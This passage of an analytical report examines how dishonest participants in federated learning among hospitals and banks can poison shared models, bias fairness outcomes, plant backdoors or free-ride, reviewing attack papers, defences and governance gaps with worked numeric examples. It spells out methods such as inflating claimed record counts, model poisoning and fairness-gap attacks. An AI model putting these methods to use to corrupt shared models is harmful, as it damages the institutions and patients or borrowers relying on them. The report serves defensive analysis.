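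Ethics boards must approve the protocols, and Dana-Farber mentions a common technical, legal and governance structure. Fred Hutch does not describe any check that a centre actually trained on its 70%. The test on the other 30% would probably expose a badly damaged model, but it would not show which centre damaged it.

Skipped work would be harder to notice, because the other centres would have to know how good the model should have been to realise that anything was missing. It does more harm in a small group than in a large one. In a simple average, losing one of four equal contributors raises the expected squared error by a third, while losing one of ten raises it by 11%.

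The US government's National Cancer Institute is building a separate network and is still writing its rules. It started with a pilot that included Oregon Health & Science University and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and in 2026 it is funding work at four other centres. The institute's *Federated Learning* page lists bylaws in progress and two agreements that the institute and the centres have been working on, a member agreement and a transactional agreement.

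In *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, McWeeney (2026) draws on that pilot to propose a review procedure for academic hospitals. Projects would get more scrutiny when their data are sensitive or their model could affect patient care. For sensitive data, the hospitals would vet the people who administer the project and each site. McWeeney considers a malicious individual inside a medical centre unlikely and outside partner organisations a more likely concern, but gives no incident figures for either judgement. No one has validated the procedure, and two of the article's authors work for NVIDIA, which makes the software used in the pilot.

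The article also describes a dispute over code updates. The researcher in charge of a model wants to send updated code directly to every site, but local administrators may see outside code as a threat to their systems. If they refuse it, the researcher depends on them to make the changes. Either way, the code runs on the site's machines, and a compromised site could alter it to damage the model.

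McWeeney lists the lack of shared accountability between partner institutions as one of the main gaps in current governance. A signed contract may not settle who must investigate when a model goes wrong and every site reports that it followed the protocol.

### A trial with thirteen banks

Shared fraud detection is the best-known kind of financial project, but Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has run it only as an experiment. Swift (2025) reports a trial with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. The model trained on data from ten million artificial transactions and was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as models trained on a single institution's data.

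Swift chose to work with established banks. For an earlier experiment, it had brought together ten leading institutions, including Deutsche Bank and HSBC. Its report on the trial with 13 banks does not describe admission rules, members' duties or audits. The trial is also weak evidence of how banks would behave in a live system, because they had no real customer data to prepare or protect and did not rely on the model to catch actual fraud. Swift plans to add participants and then run a second phase with real transactions.

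### What the software can stop

Most federated learning software offers no specific protection against bad updates, which makes contracts more important. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 platforms and found that 11 list no defence against poisoning, meaning deliberately corrupted data or updates. Of those 11, six support real deployments and five only run simulations. The remaining three offer robust aggregation.

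Chen and colleagues also argue that researchers overstate the danger, because many attacks work less well under realistic conditions. Part of their argument applies only to phones, because hospitals are not picked at random. If the coordinator picks a tenth of the phones at random each round, a particular phone has a 0.001% chance of being picked five times in a row.

### Missing reports

Kuo and colleagues, EUCAIM's onboarding guide, and the accounts of the cancer alliance and the Swift trial describe no case in which a participant cheated deliberately. However, an organisation would be unlikely to disclose such a case in a public announcement.

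The lack of reports would be reassuring if cheats were usually caught and their partners usually made it public. Suppose ten collaborations each contain a cheat (the numbers here are invented). If each cheat has a 50% chance of being publicly exposed, the chance that none is exposed is 0.1%. If each has a 2% chance, the chance that none is exposed is 82%, so the lack of reports would be very weak evidence that cheating is rare.

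The lower figure may be closer to the truth. A partner has to notice the problem and show that it was deliberate before accusing anyone. Even then, the parties may prefer to settle quietly to protect their reputations.

Honest mistakes are easier to admit than misconduct, but the interviews contain no specific case of a site that contributed faulty data by accident. They do suggest that such mistakes could go unnoticed. Two medical interviewees described a lack of confidence in other sites' results even when no error had appeared, which Kuo and colleagues associate with networks that have no supporting platform. One platform had built tools to catch silent errors. Finding the cause of an error is also difficult, because developers rarely have full access to another organisation's system. In one project, hospital IT departments refused to grant administrator access, and researchers expected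 to have to visit some hospitals in person.

An unusual result can also be correct. One interviewee noted that hospitals wait different lengths of time between contrast dye injections during a CT scan. GovTech Singapore's *Data readiness* guide warns that participants often use different coding standards or collect their data over different periods. It includes a separate evaluation of the shared model at each participant. This evaluation can show where the model performs badly, but the cause might be faulty data or different patients.

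### Whether contracts are enough

Contracts and reputation may well be enough for groups like the four cancer centres. The members know each other, presumably expect to work together again, and have little to gain by skipping the training itself. One interviewee described datasets of dozens to low hundreds of records per institution, for which computing costs are not a burden. Preparing the data takes more work, but a network like EUCAIM requires much of that work, and checks some of it, before a hospital can take part in training. A hospital that then skipped the training would risk its place in the network, after months of approvals and data conversion, to save a small amount of computing.

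This argument is weaker for biased results, where the gain can be much larger than a computing bill. A contract also raises the penalty for cheating but does little to raise the chance of detection, and deterrence depends on the product of the two. If a contract requires five passes over the data and a hospital makes one, the other members have a claim for breach of contract but probably no way to find out that the hospital skipped the other four.

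The good experience so far also comes from organisations that chose each other. Kuo and colleagues found that collaborations tend to form only between organisations of similar size, and that worries about competition and unequal benefits keep others out. Both the National Cancer Institute and Swift want to add members, which will make it harder to maintain trust based on years of joint work, particularly among banks that compete for the same customers.

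## Biased results as a goal

A participant biases the result when it deliberately shifts the final model or estimate, in a direction it prefers, from what it would have been had the participant trained as agreed. That honest result may not be the one the other participants would like. In the earlier example, the hospital with sicker patients moves the joint estimate from 3.0 to 3.1 days by training honestly, and to 3.25 days by tripling its updates. Only the 0.15-day difference between 3.1 and 3.25 counts as bias.

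### Sabotage, backdoors and honest differences

Most research on corrupted updates deals with goals other than biased results. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks by which inputs the model gets wrong. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on inputs of every kind. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify a particular set of inputs. A backdoor makes it misclassify inputs with a certain property, such as photographs of cars with stripes in the background, or inputs with an added trigger pattern. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that a malicious participant can plant a backdoor in a shared model through its updates.

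Suppose ten banks train a loan model together. Sabotage would lead to bad decisions about all sorts of applicants. A backdoor would leave ordinary decisions unchanged but approve, for example, any application for exactly 7,777 euros. A biased result would be a lower approval rate for everyone from one district. This last case resembles a targeted attack, but a biased result need not involve misclassification. A malicious participant can also raise an estimate of the average hospital stay by a fifth of a day, even though such an estimate has no classes.

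Some attacks combine these goals. *GuardFed* (2025) describes one in which malicious participants swap the sensitive attribute in their records (recording men as women, for example) to make the model unfair, and also add noise to their updates to make it less accurate. Each participant can do both, or they can divide the two tasks between them. A participant who only wants a biased result has no reason to add noise, which makes the model worse and draws attention.

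Honest data can also make a model unfair to a group. Suppose bank A's creditworthy applicants are 99 men and one woman, and it approves them all, while bank B's are one man and 99 women, and it rejects them all. Neither bank treats its men and women differently, but together they approve 99% of the men and 1% of the women. In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) used Lean to verify a case with the same gap of 98 percentage points. No bank in such a case has biased the result, because each did what it agreed to do.

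### A hospital with its own standard

The definition is harder to apply to a hospital that relabels borderline cases by a standard it believes is right. Suppose ten hospitals with 1,000 scans each train a cancer detector. One has 100 borderline scans that the others would mark as healthy, and it marks them all as suspicious because its radiologists believe in early treatment. This raises the share of scans marked as suspicious by ten percentage points in its own data and by one point in the combined data.

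Whether a hospital biases the result by labelling borderline scans as diseased depends on what the hospitals agreed. If they never agreed how to label such scans, the hospital has broken no promise, and its labels reflect an honest difference between institutions. If they agreed to label them as healthy and the hospital knowingly ignores this to make the detector more cautious, it is deliberately shifting the result in a direction it prefers. The detector may even improve, but the other hospitals get a model they did not agree to. If the hospital misread the agreement, it has made a mistake.

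The update is the same in all three cases, so the coordinator cannot use it to tell them apart. A written labelling standard helps because an auditor can check a sample of labelled scans against it without guessing at anyone's motives. Without a standard, one sign of bad faith would be a hospital labelling scans one way for training and another way in its patients' files.

### How far one hospital can move the result

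The ten hospitals in the earlier example have equal weight, and each has a local mean of 3.0 days and starts from w = 2.0. Now nine of them train honestly, while the tenth acts as if its mean were 5.0, perhaps because it would profit from a higher estimate.

1. In the first round, each honest hospital sends 0.1 × (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.10. The cheat sends 0.1 × (5.0 − 2.0) = 0.30.
2. The average update is (9 × 0.10 + 0.30)/10 = 0.12, so w moves to 2.12 instead of 2.10.
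3. In the second round, the honest hospitals send 0.088 and the cheat sends 0.288. The average is 0.108 and w moves to 2.228.
4. Training settles at w = (9 × 3.0 + 5.0)/10 = 3.2, where the cheat still sends 0.18 in every round and each honest hospital sends −0.02, which cancels it exactly.

In general,

shift in the result = weight of the cheat × (false mean − true mean)

With ten equal hospitals, the shift is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 days. The same lie would shift the result by 0.5 days in a group of four and by 0.02 days in a group of a hundred. To shift the result by 0.2 days among a hundred hospitals, the cheating hospital would have to act as if its patients stayed 23 days on average.

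The cheat can also increase its weight by overstating its record count. If every hospital has 1,000 records but the cheat claims 3,000, its weight rises to 3,000/12,000, or a quarter, and w settles at 3.5. If it claims 9,000, its weight is half and w settles at 4.0. Overstating the count has no effect if the cheat's mean is the same as everyone else's. But for the hospital with sicker patients, claiming three times its records has the same effect as tripling its updates, and doesn't require falsifying any record.

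The cheating participant also has to keep cheating to maintain the shift. If it returns to honest training, the shift shrinks by a tenth each round, and after ten rounds only 0.07 of the 0.2 is left. Neural networks may recover more slowly. Meerza and Liu (2024), in *EAB-FL*, launched a fairness attack in a single round and found that the bias persisted through an extended period of honest training. However, they made every participant malicious in that round, not just one hospital.

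### False data and false updates

The hospital can arrive at 0.30 in two ways. It can add two days to every stay in its records and then run the agreed training, which is data poisoning, or it can leave the records alone and change the update, which is model poisoning. The coordinator receives the same number in both cases, but only model poisoning departs from the agreed computation.

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews several forms of data poisoning. In label flipping, the participant changes the labels, for instance by marking defaulted loans as repaid. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels alone and alters the rest of the record. This suits an attacker when someone else certifies the labels, though Raj and colleagues consider it unfeasible when participants' data differ. Participants can also invent records or take them from an unrelated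 source.

Model poisoning can do more damage than data poisoning, because an update produced by training on data can only take certain values. If no one would believe a stay longer than 30 days, false records can raise the tenth hospital's mean to at most 30 and the joint estimate to at most 5.7. A directly altered update has no such limit under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks, in which some slopes can only be 0 or 1 whatever the data.

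Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning mainly by how much access the attacker has. In their account, a data poisoner can change the data stored on a device but cannot break into the training software. That distinction fits an outsider who attacks phones, but a dishonest hospital runs its own software on its own records, so it can use either method.

### Training for a wider gap

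The best-measured biased results are attacks on group fairness, which change how a model treats one group of people compared with another. A common measure is the demographic parity gap:

|P(positive prediction | group 0) − P(positive prediction | group 1)|

If a model approves 60% of the applicants in one group and 40% in the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.20. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference measured only among people who qualify, such as borrowers who would repay. Equalised odds also compares the groups' error rates among people who do not qualify.

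Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, change what the malicious client tries to minimise. An honest client minimises its ordinary loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit its data. The malicious client minimises

ordinary loss − λ × fairness gap

The model therefore scores better if it predicts well and if it treats the two groups more differently. A larger λ means the client accepts more errors for a wider gap. Because the gap is an absolute difference, the score does not depend on which group loses. In practice, training will presumably harm whichever group already gets fewer positive predictions. A participant who wanted to favour a particular group would have a more specific aim than the one in this experiment.

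Kasyap and colleagues tested the attack with ten participants, 50 rounds and one pass over the data per round, and averaged the results of ten runs. Their main dataset was Adult, which contains census records used to predict whether someone has a high income. With randomly divided data and plain averaging, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.371 to 0.443 with one malicious client and to 0.498 with two. If each group had 1,000 people, one malicious client would widen the gap by about 72 positive predictions. Accuracy was 0.708 without an attack, 0.724 with one malicious client and 0.713 with two.

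They also ran the attack against robust aggregation rules and two methods for making models fairer. FairFed adjusts each participant's weight according to how its fairness compares with the overall level. FairTrade has participants balance fairness against accuracy during training. The table shows the demographic parity gap for each method, with accuracy in the last column.

| Aggregation method | No attack | One malicious | Two malicious | Accuracy (none / one / two) |
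|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 | 0.708 / 0.724 / 0.713 |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 | 0.670 / 0.726 / 0.717 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.353 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.696 / 0.717 / 0.724 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 | 0.724 / 0.720 / 0.721 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 | 0.717 / 0.719 / 0.717 |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 | 0.708 / 0.723 / 0.714 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.708 / 0.700 / 0.697 |

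With two malicious clients, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean kept the increase in the gap to less than half of what plain averaging allowed. FairFed made almost no difference, which Kasyap and colleagues attribute to the random division of the data. When all participants have similar data, FairFed gives them nearly identical scores and so has no basis for treating them differently. FairTrade did not prevent the gap from growing, but even with two malicious clients its model was much fairer than the one plain averaging produced when all clients were honest.

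The row for Krum gives reason for caution about small differences. Krum adopts a single participant's model in each round, and Kasyap and colleagues say it did not pick the malicious one. Yet the gap under Krum rose by 0.116 with one malicious client, more than under plain averaging. If the malicious model was never used, the increase must have come mostly from which honest model Krum selected. The published results give no spread across the ten runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the other increases could be chance. The steady rise under plain averaging as the number of malicious clients goes from zero to two is more convincing than any single comparison.

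Kasyap and colleagues say that the attack increases bias by up to 90%, but they calculate this by dividing the increase by the final gap rather than the starting one. The 90% figure comes from FairTrade on a dataset called KDD, where the gap grew tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.010, but was still only one percentage point. By their method, one malicious client on Adult raises the gap under plain averaging by 16%, compared with 19% when measured against the starting value.

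### When institutions have different data

The formula from the hospital example gives a rough estimate of these results. If gaps averaged like lengths of stay, and each malicious client's own model had the largest possible gap of 1, the shared model's gap on Adult would be 0.9 × 0.371 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.434 with one malicious client and 0.497 with two. The measured values are close, at 0.443 and 0.498. But averaging neural networks does not simply average their gaps, and the formula does not fit the results on other data.

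Kasyap and colleagues also divided the data by an attribute, to imitate banks that each draw applicants from a different population. Under plain averaging, the gap rose from 0.314 to 0.591 with one malicious client and to 0.986 with two. The simple formula predicts 0.383 and 0.451. A gap of 0.986 means the model gives nearly everyone in one group a positive prediction and nearly everyone in the other a negative one.

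Accuracy fell in this experiment from 0.723 to 0.596 and then 0.503. Against one malicious client, the robust rules did much better than plain averaging. The median, for example, had a gap of 0.415 and an accuracy of 0.677. The robust rules failed against two malicious clients, with gaps between 0.946 and 0.987. FairTrade still kept the gap at 0.085 against two, but its accuracy fell from 0.753 to 0.578.

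This division of the data is closer than a random one to what hospitals and banks would have, so the result matters more than its place in the paper suggests. The attack looks both more harmful and easier to notice here. Participants could hardly overlook a drop of 22 percentage points, although they might attribute it to differences in their data. Kasyap and colleagues weight participants by their number of records but do not report how many the malicious clients held in this experiment. If each held more than a tenth, their weight would explain part of the damage.

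It is also unclear how well the attack would work in a larger group. Kasyap and colleagues mention a test with 50 participants but give no results for it. A single malicious participant among 50 equal participants would have a weight of 2%, compared with 10% among ten.

### An earlier attack on a chosen group

In Meerza and Liu's attack, EAB-FL, the malicious client picks which group to harm. It first trains normally, then finds examples in its own data that make the model worse for that group and uses them to adjust parts of the network that contribute little to predictions about everyone else. This attack fits the definition of a biased result better than a formula that widens the gap in either direction. Meerza and Liu suggest that an attacker might use it to discriminate against or favour particular groups in loan decisions.

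Meerza and Liu tested their attack on the Adult dataset with race as the sensitive attribute, and gave each participant a 20% chance of being malicious. Under plain averaging, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.27 to 0.44 and accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. With FairFed, the gap rose from 0.19 to 0.30. Meerza and Liu measure the gap between one group and the whole population, so their figures are not comparable with those of Kasyap and colleagues. If the two groups are equally large, this gap is half the gap between the groups.

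Kasyap and colleagues got a very different result when they ran EAB-FL. With one malicious client in ten and plain averaging, the gap on Adult was 0.371, the same as without an attack. Their share of malicious participants was, on average, half that in the original paper, and the two papers may have divided the data differently. The strength of a fairness attack clearly depends a good deal on such choices, so a result from one experiment is weak evidence of how strong the attack would be in another set-up.

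Meerza and Liu's tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, show how the effects of biasing a model differ from those of sabotaging it. In the paper's main experiment on these photographs, the model without any attack had an accuracy of 91% and a parity gap of 0.21. Five attacks designed to ruin the model reduced its accuracy to between 49% and 55%. Their parity gaps were between 0.21 and 0.31, so some of them widened the gap a little, but only as a side effect of breaking the model. EAB-FL left accuracy at 83% and produced a gap of 0.50.

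### How well accuracy survives

Both papers report that their attacks largely preserve accuracy, but the models of Kasyap and colleagues were not very accurate to begin with. Adult has three negative cases for every positive one, so a model that always predicts "negative" would be right 75% of the time if the test data have the same proportions. The shared model was right 71% of the time. Shared models also fell below the equivalent baseline on three of the other four datasets. There can be good reasons for this, such as training a model to pay more attention to the rarer class. Still, a weak model has less accuracy to lose in an attack, so the result might not hold for a model that a bank would use.

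Trivedi and colleagues tested the claim more directly. They trained models with three participants, one of them malicious, and compared the malicious participant's accuracy with the results of a run on the same data in which every participant was honest. Their malicious participant also subtracts a multiple of a fairness gap from its loss, and they tried four multipliers from 0.25 to 2.

The malicious model lost little accuracy on records of credit-card customers in Taiwan. At a multiplier of 0.5, it lost about half a percentage point and had an equal opportunity gap of 0.550. At 1, it lost 3.8 points and had a gap of 0.567. On Adult, it lost 5.7 points at the lowest setting and 18 to 24 points at the others. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, it lost 4 points at the lowest setting, where the attack hardly widened the gap, and 14.5 points at the highest.

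These losses are consistent with the steady accuracy that Kasyap and colleagues found on Adult, because Trivedi and colleagues measured the malicious participant's own model. In a group of ten, averaging with nine honest models can hide much of the damage. A coordinator might notice the drop if it examined each model separately, but it would not if it saw only the sum.

In the Taiwanese runs with the strongest attack, the honest participants' gaps were between 0.41 and 0.54, depending on the aggregation rule, so a malicious model with a gap of 0.55 was only slightly more unfair than some honest ones. The attack was hard to see in the accuracy figures partly because it changed so little.

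The same overlap weakens the defence that Trivedi and colleagues propose, which gives less weight to participants whose models treat groups more unequally on their own data. On the Taiwanese records, this cut the malicious participant's weight from a third to 0.198 at a multiplier of 0.5. On Adult, at the three lower settings, the malicious participant got slightly more than a third (between 0.335 and 0.343), because its score was better than the honest average. The method also relies on each participant to report its own score truthfully, which a bank that is already falsifying its updates would have little reason to do. Trivedi and colleagues call this reliance the method's sharpest limitation.

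*Secure Model Aggregation Against Poisoning Attacks for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a related conflict. Some methods give rare data extra weight so that unusual participants can contribute properly to the model. Because poisoned data are also rare, these methods can strengthen an attack. For example, they would give extra weight to data from a hospital that invented diseases as well as data from one that treats rare diseases.

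### Results on financial data

The effects on financial data are mostly smaller than on Adult. Kasyap and colleagues tested two financial datasets, dividing the records randomly among ten participants. On Default, which appears to be the same Taiwanese credit-card data, the parity gap under plain averaging rose from 0.108 to 0.129 with one malicious participant and 0.201 with two. On Bank, it rose from 0.099 to 0.108 with one and 0.135 with two. Accuracy stayed almost the same on Bank and rose slightly on Default.

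With 1,000 people in each group, one malicious client widens the difference by 21 people on Default and 9 on Bank. A lender might not notice a change of this size, since honest differences between banks can easily be larger. It could still matter to the people affected, and to a bank that has to answer to a regulator. Two malicious clients widen it by 93 people on Default and 36 on Bank, but two banks would have to cheat in the same direction.

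Trivedi and colleagues report much larger equal opportunity gaps on the Taiwanese records, but the set-ups are hardly comparable. Their malicious participant is one of three instead of one of ten, and the gap of 0.550 is for that participant's own model. Under plain averaging, the participant kept its full share of the weight, 21% on the Taiwanese data and 39.5% on German Credit, however unfair its model became.

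These experiments used data on income, credit, law students, faces and film ratings, but no medical records, so any estimate of the harm a dishonest hospital could do is an extrapolation. All of them simulated institutions by dividing a public dataset. Real banks differ in more ways than a random division can reproduce, and the one experiment that divided the Adult dataset by an attribute gave very different results from the rest.

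### The case that poisoning is a minor threat

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have greatly overstated the danger of poisoning. Earlier experiments often assumed that an attacker controls 20% or more of the participants. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, that would mean at least 200 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device.

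At those levels, even plain averaging withstood the attacks fairly well in their simulations. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, data poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% and model poisoning reduced it to 82.9%. With robust aggregation, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious.

This is good evidence about phones, but one cheat in a group of ten hospitals is already 10% of the participants and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that under plain averaging, one model poisoner can stop the model from learning as soon as the coordinator selects that participant.

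Researchers who tested data poisoning in cross-silo training report that it is completely ineffective, even against plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning in this setting because they think it too unlikely. An outsider would have to break into a bank's professionally maintained software and keep access for a long time, or several institutions would have to risk a breach of contract by colluding.

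That argument leaves out a bank that itself chooses to cheat. Such a bank does not need to break into any system, and under plain averaging it does not need partners. The only remaining protection is the deterrent effect of contracts and criminal liability.

The experimental claim is stronger, but it concerns sabotage. Shejwalkar and colleagues measure an attack by how much it reduces accuracy on arbitrary inputs, and a biased result may barely reduce that accuracy. In the hospital example, suppose that individual stays vary around the mean of 3.0 days with a variance of 4. If a hospital uses w to predict how long a patient will stay, its average squared error is 4.00 at w = 3.0 and 4.04 at w = 3.2. The error grows by 1%, although the estimate is almost 7% too high. An attack that fails as sabotage can therefore still benefit someone who is paid according to the estimate.

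Their main practical advice, to cap how much data each participant can contribute, also suits phones better than hospitals. They treat up to 100 times the average as a realistic size for a poisoned dataset. If nine hospitals have 1,000 records each and the tenth claims 100,000, federated averaging gives the tenth about 92% of the weight. A cap can help in a small group, but it would have to be close to what an ordinary member holds, so it would also reduce the influence of a large hospital with genuine records.

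Later work has supported both sides. The 2026 survey of platforms by Chen and colleagues likewise found that many attacks weaken under realistic conditions. But one of the five sabotage attacks that Meerza and Liu tried on the celebrity photographs came from Shejwalkar and colleagues, and it left the model with an accuracy of 51%. In Meerza and Liu's main experiment on those photographs, each participant had a 10% chance of being malicious. That is at least a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, but in a group of ten institutions it amounts to one member.

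## Skipped computation as a goal

A participant can also shift the result by skipping computation, which means doing less local work than agreed while claiming to have done it all. Such a participant need not want to steer the model, and it normally hopes that the others will train a good one because it expects to receive that model too.

### What a participant can leave out

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records and agrees to make five passes over them in batches of 50, which comes to 100 training steps per round. It can fall short in several ways:

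- It does no training and sends back the model unchanged, or sends an invented update.
- It makes one pass instead of five and stops after 20 steps.
- It makes all five passes, but over only 200 of its records, which also takes 20 steps.
- It takes all 100 steps but leaves out another duty, such as cleaning the records, adding privacy noise or testing the shared model.

*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes participants that skip part of the training from those that use fake or low-quality data.

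The duties in the last item may need little computing, but omitting them can do more harm than not training. Suppose the ten hospitals agree to remove same-day discharges, which count as stays of zero days, and each hospital's mean stay is then 3.0 days. If one hospital leaves them in and they make up a fifth of its records, its mean falls to 2.4 days and the joint estimate to 2.94. If that hospital had sent no update, the estimate would have stayed at 3.0.

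Leaving out privacy noise gives every hospital a slightly more accurate model, but it can weaken privacy protection for patients at all of them. Suppose ten hospitals use secure aggregation and each adds a tenth of the total noise variance. If one adds none, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum falls by about 5%. With Gaussian noise and a fixed δ, this raises ε by about 5% for every hospital. If five add none, ε rises by 41%. If each hospital instead adds enough noise to protect its own update, a hospital that adds none exposes only its own patients.

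### Dropouts, small datasets and withheld records

A hospital that drops out openly has not skipped computation in this sense, because it makes no false claim. Korneev and Ramon likewise record separately whether a protocol can handle dropouts and whether it can handle dishonest parties. After an open dropout, the coordinator can average the other nine updates, and training continues at its normal speed.

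Faults can make an honest participant look like a cheat. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026) focuses on participants that crash or lose their connection for a long time. It also describes a harder case, in which a software bug or wrong configuration makes a participant train with settings other than those the coordinator sent. If a hospital's software mistakenly makes one pass over its data instead of five, the hospital sends the same update as it would if it had skipped the other four to save money.

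A hospital with few records is not cheating either, provided it reports the true number. Suppose individual stays have a variance of 4 and all ten hospitals have 1,000 records from the same population. The joint mean has a standard error of 0.020 days. If the tenth hospital has only 200 records and says so, the standard error rises to 0.021. If it claims 1,000 but trains on a random 200, the standard error is 0.024, because the coordinator gives those 200 records the weight of 1,000. The false count therefore adds more error than the missing records do.

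A hospital can also do all the promised computation but break its promise about data by withholding some records. In the example with 1,000 records, it could complete its 100 steps by making 25 passes over only 200 records. This saves no computing, but it might appeal to a hospital that wants to keep its rare cases from competitors.

### One idle hospital in ten

In the running example, ten hospitals with local means of 3.0 days start from w = 2.0 and take one step of size 0.1 per round. Suppose one of them sends zero every round.

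1. In the first round, nine hospitals send 0.10 and the idle one sends 0. The average is 0.09 instead of 0.10, so w moves to 2.09.
2. Each round leaves 91% of the remaining error instead of 90%. After 20 rounds, the error is 0.15 of its starting size instead of 0.12.
3. Training still settles at 3.0, but it takes 23 rounds to get as close as ten honest hospitals get in 20.

The idle hospital does more damage if its patients differ from the others'. Suppose its local mean is 5.0. With ten honest hospitals, w would settle at 3.2. Without its updates, w settles at 3.0, so the estimate is 0.2 days too low. A hospital with a true mean of 3.0 can shift the estimate by the same amount by pretending that its mean is 5.0. A hospital can also pursue both goals at once by staying idle to keep its long stays out of the estimate.

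Doing part of the work has an intermediate effect. Suppose the hospitals agree to take five steps per round instead of one. Five steps close 41% of the distance between w and the local mean, while one step closes 10%. If the hospital with a mean of 5.0 takes only one step, its influence on the result drops from 10% to 2.6%, about a quarter of its proper level, and w settles at 3.05.

The slowdown depends on what an idle hospital sends. If it imitates recent changes in the shared model instead of sending zero, the error after 20 rounds in the original example is again 0.12. Training appears to run at full speed, but the result still leaves out the idle hospital's patients.

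### Free-riders that never train and free-riders that stop

Nakamura distinguishes static free-riders, which never train, from dynamic free-riders, which train honestly at first and stop later. Other researchers use the terms anonymous and selfish free-riders, which also appear in the survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues. A static free-rider may have no usable data at all. A dynamic free-rider has data and has shown that it can train on them, and it may alternate between training and idling.

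In a network that checks its members' data before admitting them, dynamic free-riding seems the more likely of the two. Its effect depends on when the participant trains. Suppose the hospital with a mean of 5.0 trains in only ten of 50 rounds. If it trains in the first ten and then sends zero, w ends at about 3.0, as if the hospital had never taken part. If it sends zero for the first 40 rounds and trains in the last ten, w ends at 3.12, more than halfway from 3.0 to the 3.2 it would reach if the hospital trained in every round.

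Stricker and colleagues expect something similar in larger models, where later training can make the model forget an early participant's contribution and the participant can refresh it by returning late in training. Honest work at the start may therefore build a good reputation but have little effect on the final model. In Nakamura's main experiments, which run for 50 to 100 rounds, free-riders train honestly for two rounds and then stop. Their effect on the final model is probably close to that of participants that never trained.

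### The first analyses

Lin, Du and Liu (2019) describe themselves in *Free-riders in Federated Learning* as the first to study the problem. They suggest two main reasons a participant might send fake updates: it has no data it can use, perhaps because of privacy concerns, or it wants to save computing resources. In their account, the reward for taking part is either money or the right to use the finished model.

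Lin and colleagues also consider a participant that lacks the right data but is willing to compute, so it trains on another dataset. It skips no computation, but its work is of little use to the other participants. Lin and colleagues expect the coordinator to catch it easily by testing its model on held-out data.

Lin and colleagues tested fake updates ranging from random numbers to imitations of recent changes in the shared model. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 participants and mostly a single free-rider. They studied how to recognise free-riders and did not measure how much worse the model gets. They also assume that a free-rider never trains. Their reason is that a participant without data cannot train, but this does not cover their other case, a participant that has data and wants to save computing.

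*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proves that training with free-riders converges on average to the model that the honest participants would have trained by themselves. This holds whether the free-riders return the model unchanged or add random noise with a mean of zero to disguise what they are doing.

The speed depends on how many records the free-riders claim to have. If all honest participants learn at the same rate, the part of the error that remains after each round is

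(honest share of claimed records) × η + (idle share)

where η is the part of the distance to its own optimum that an honest participant leaves after its local training. In the hospital example, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91. With five idle hospitals out of ten, training would need about twice as many rounds to reach the same error, and with nine it would need about ten times as many.

The proof requires at least one honest participant, and training among the honest participants must converge. Each participant's error function must be roughly bowl-shaped around its minimum, and the randomness from training in small batches must behave like Gaussian noise. The main theorem concerns the average over many runs. A single run can end some distance from that average, and this scatter grows with the number of records the free-riders claim. The scatter disappears if the noise in both the honest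 and the fake updates fades to zero as training goes on.

Fraboni and colleagues tested this with five honest participants on handwritten digits, small photographs and the text of Shakespeare. They added one, five or 45 free-riders, each of which claimed to hold as many records as the average honest participant. On Shakespeare, the error on the training data fell slightly more slowly when half the participants were free-riders. When 90% were free-riders, it fell too slowly for training to reach the optimum in a reasonable number of rounds.

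The final accuracy nevertheless stayed within the range of 30 runs with only honest participants. Fraboni and colleagues explain that honest training reaches this accuracy early and that further rounds add little. Nakamura assumes that fewer than half of the participants are free-riders, because the model would otherwise be unlikely to improve. These experiments suggest that a few honest participants with enough data can still train a usable model if the others are willing to wait.

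The comparison leaves out what may be the main loss for a group of hospitals, which is how much better the model would have been if the idle hospital had trained on its records. The free-riders in these experiments have no data, so the model that the five honest participants train alone is the best available. Measuring the loss would require a comparison with a model trained by six honest participants.

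### What the work costs

Skipping the training itself probably saves very little in most hospital projects. Lin and colleagues mention saving processor time as a motive, and Nakamura lists computation, maintenance and coordination among the continuing costs of taking part, but neither gives a figure.

For a rough estimate, suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans and trains on each one five times in each of 50 rounds, which means processing 2.5 million scans in all. If we assume a rented graphics processor costs 3 dollars an hour and handles 200 scans per second, the whole run takes about 3.5 hours and costs about 10 dollars. With large three-dimensional scans that take a second each, the run would take 694 hours and cost about 2,100 dollars.

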